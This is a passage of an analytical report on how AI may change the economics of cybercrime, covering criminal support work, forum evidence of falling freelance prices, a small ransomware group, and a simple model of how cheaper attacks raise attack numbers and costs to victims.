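Extortion, like other kinds of cybercrime, depends on routine support work. Collier and colleagues list server administration, customer service, avoiding the police, responding when hosting companies ban a service, and enforcing the service's own rules. A model could answer many customers' questions. It could also help move a banned service to a new host, but the criminal would still need to find a host that will accept it.

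Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents for logistics in the forum posts they collected up to December 2025. They later added data up to July 2026 and found some discussion of agents doing dull administrative and maintenance work. Forum users also reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce.

Falling prices are some of the best market evidence of displacement so far, because one would expect them if customers could get code from a model instead of a programmer. They suggest that AI threatens the incomes of freelance programmers more than those of launderers. The evidence is still indirect. Forum members also do legitimate work, where AI has had similar effects, so the price falls may have little to do with criminal customers. The study also covers only forums that anyone can join, so it would miss changes inside closed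 gangs.

For analysts and negotiators, there are individual cases but no data on jobs or pay. ScanNetSecurity's *中核メンバーわずか 9 人、AI とアフィリエイト活用で数カ月でトップクラスのランサムウェア犯罪組織に* (2026), a Japanese article on research by the security company Check Point, describes a leading ransomware group with only nine core members. The headline attributes the group's rapid rise to both AI and affiliates. Affiliates are people, so much of the labour may have moved outside the core group, and the group's small size does not prove that AI has replaced analysts or negotiators.

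Easier coding has not made most forum users rich. Hughes and colleagues found that users often announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some mentioned supplementing their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. Writing the software was evidently not these users' main obstacle to making money.

### More attacks for the same money

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 than the year before, while their total income barely changed. If so, the average claimed attack earned about a third less. Gangs may exaggerate their claims, and the figures do not show that AI caused the increase, but they are consistent with more attackers competing for the same payments.

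Cheaper attacks can produce this result even if no victim pays a cent more. Suppose victims as a group pay a fixed total P each year, and each attack costs k. New attackers have a reason to join as long as the average attack earns more than it costs, so the number of attacks tends towards

N = P / k

If P is $100 million and an attack costs $50,000, there will be about 2,000 attacks. If AI halves the cost, there will be about 4,000. This is the productivity effect without any growth in income, because all the savings go into extra attacks.

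Victims would be much worse off, since even those who refuse to pay have to repair the damage. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. At that rate, the extra 2,000 attacks would cost victims $3.4 billion while adding nothing to criminals' total income. The total cost would probably be lower, because cheaper attacks would reach smaller organisations with less to repair.

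The total that victims pay could grow if AI finds secrets that people will pay to protect, as Carlini and colleagues expect, or shrink if repeated extortion persuades more victims that paying is useless. Hughes and colleagues found signs of saturation in other kinds of online fraud. Forum users complained of warier victims and lower profits, and often responded by trying to automate further.
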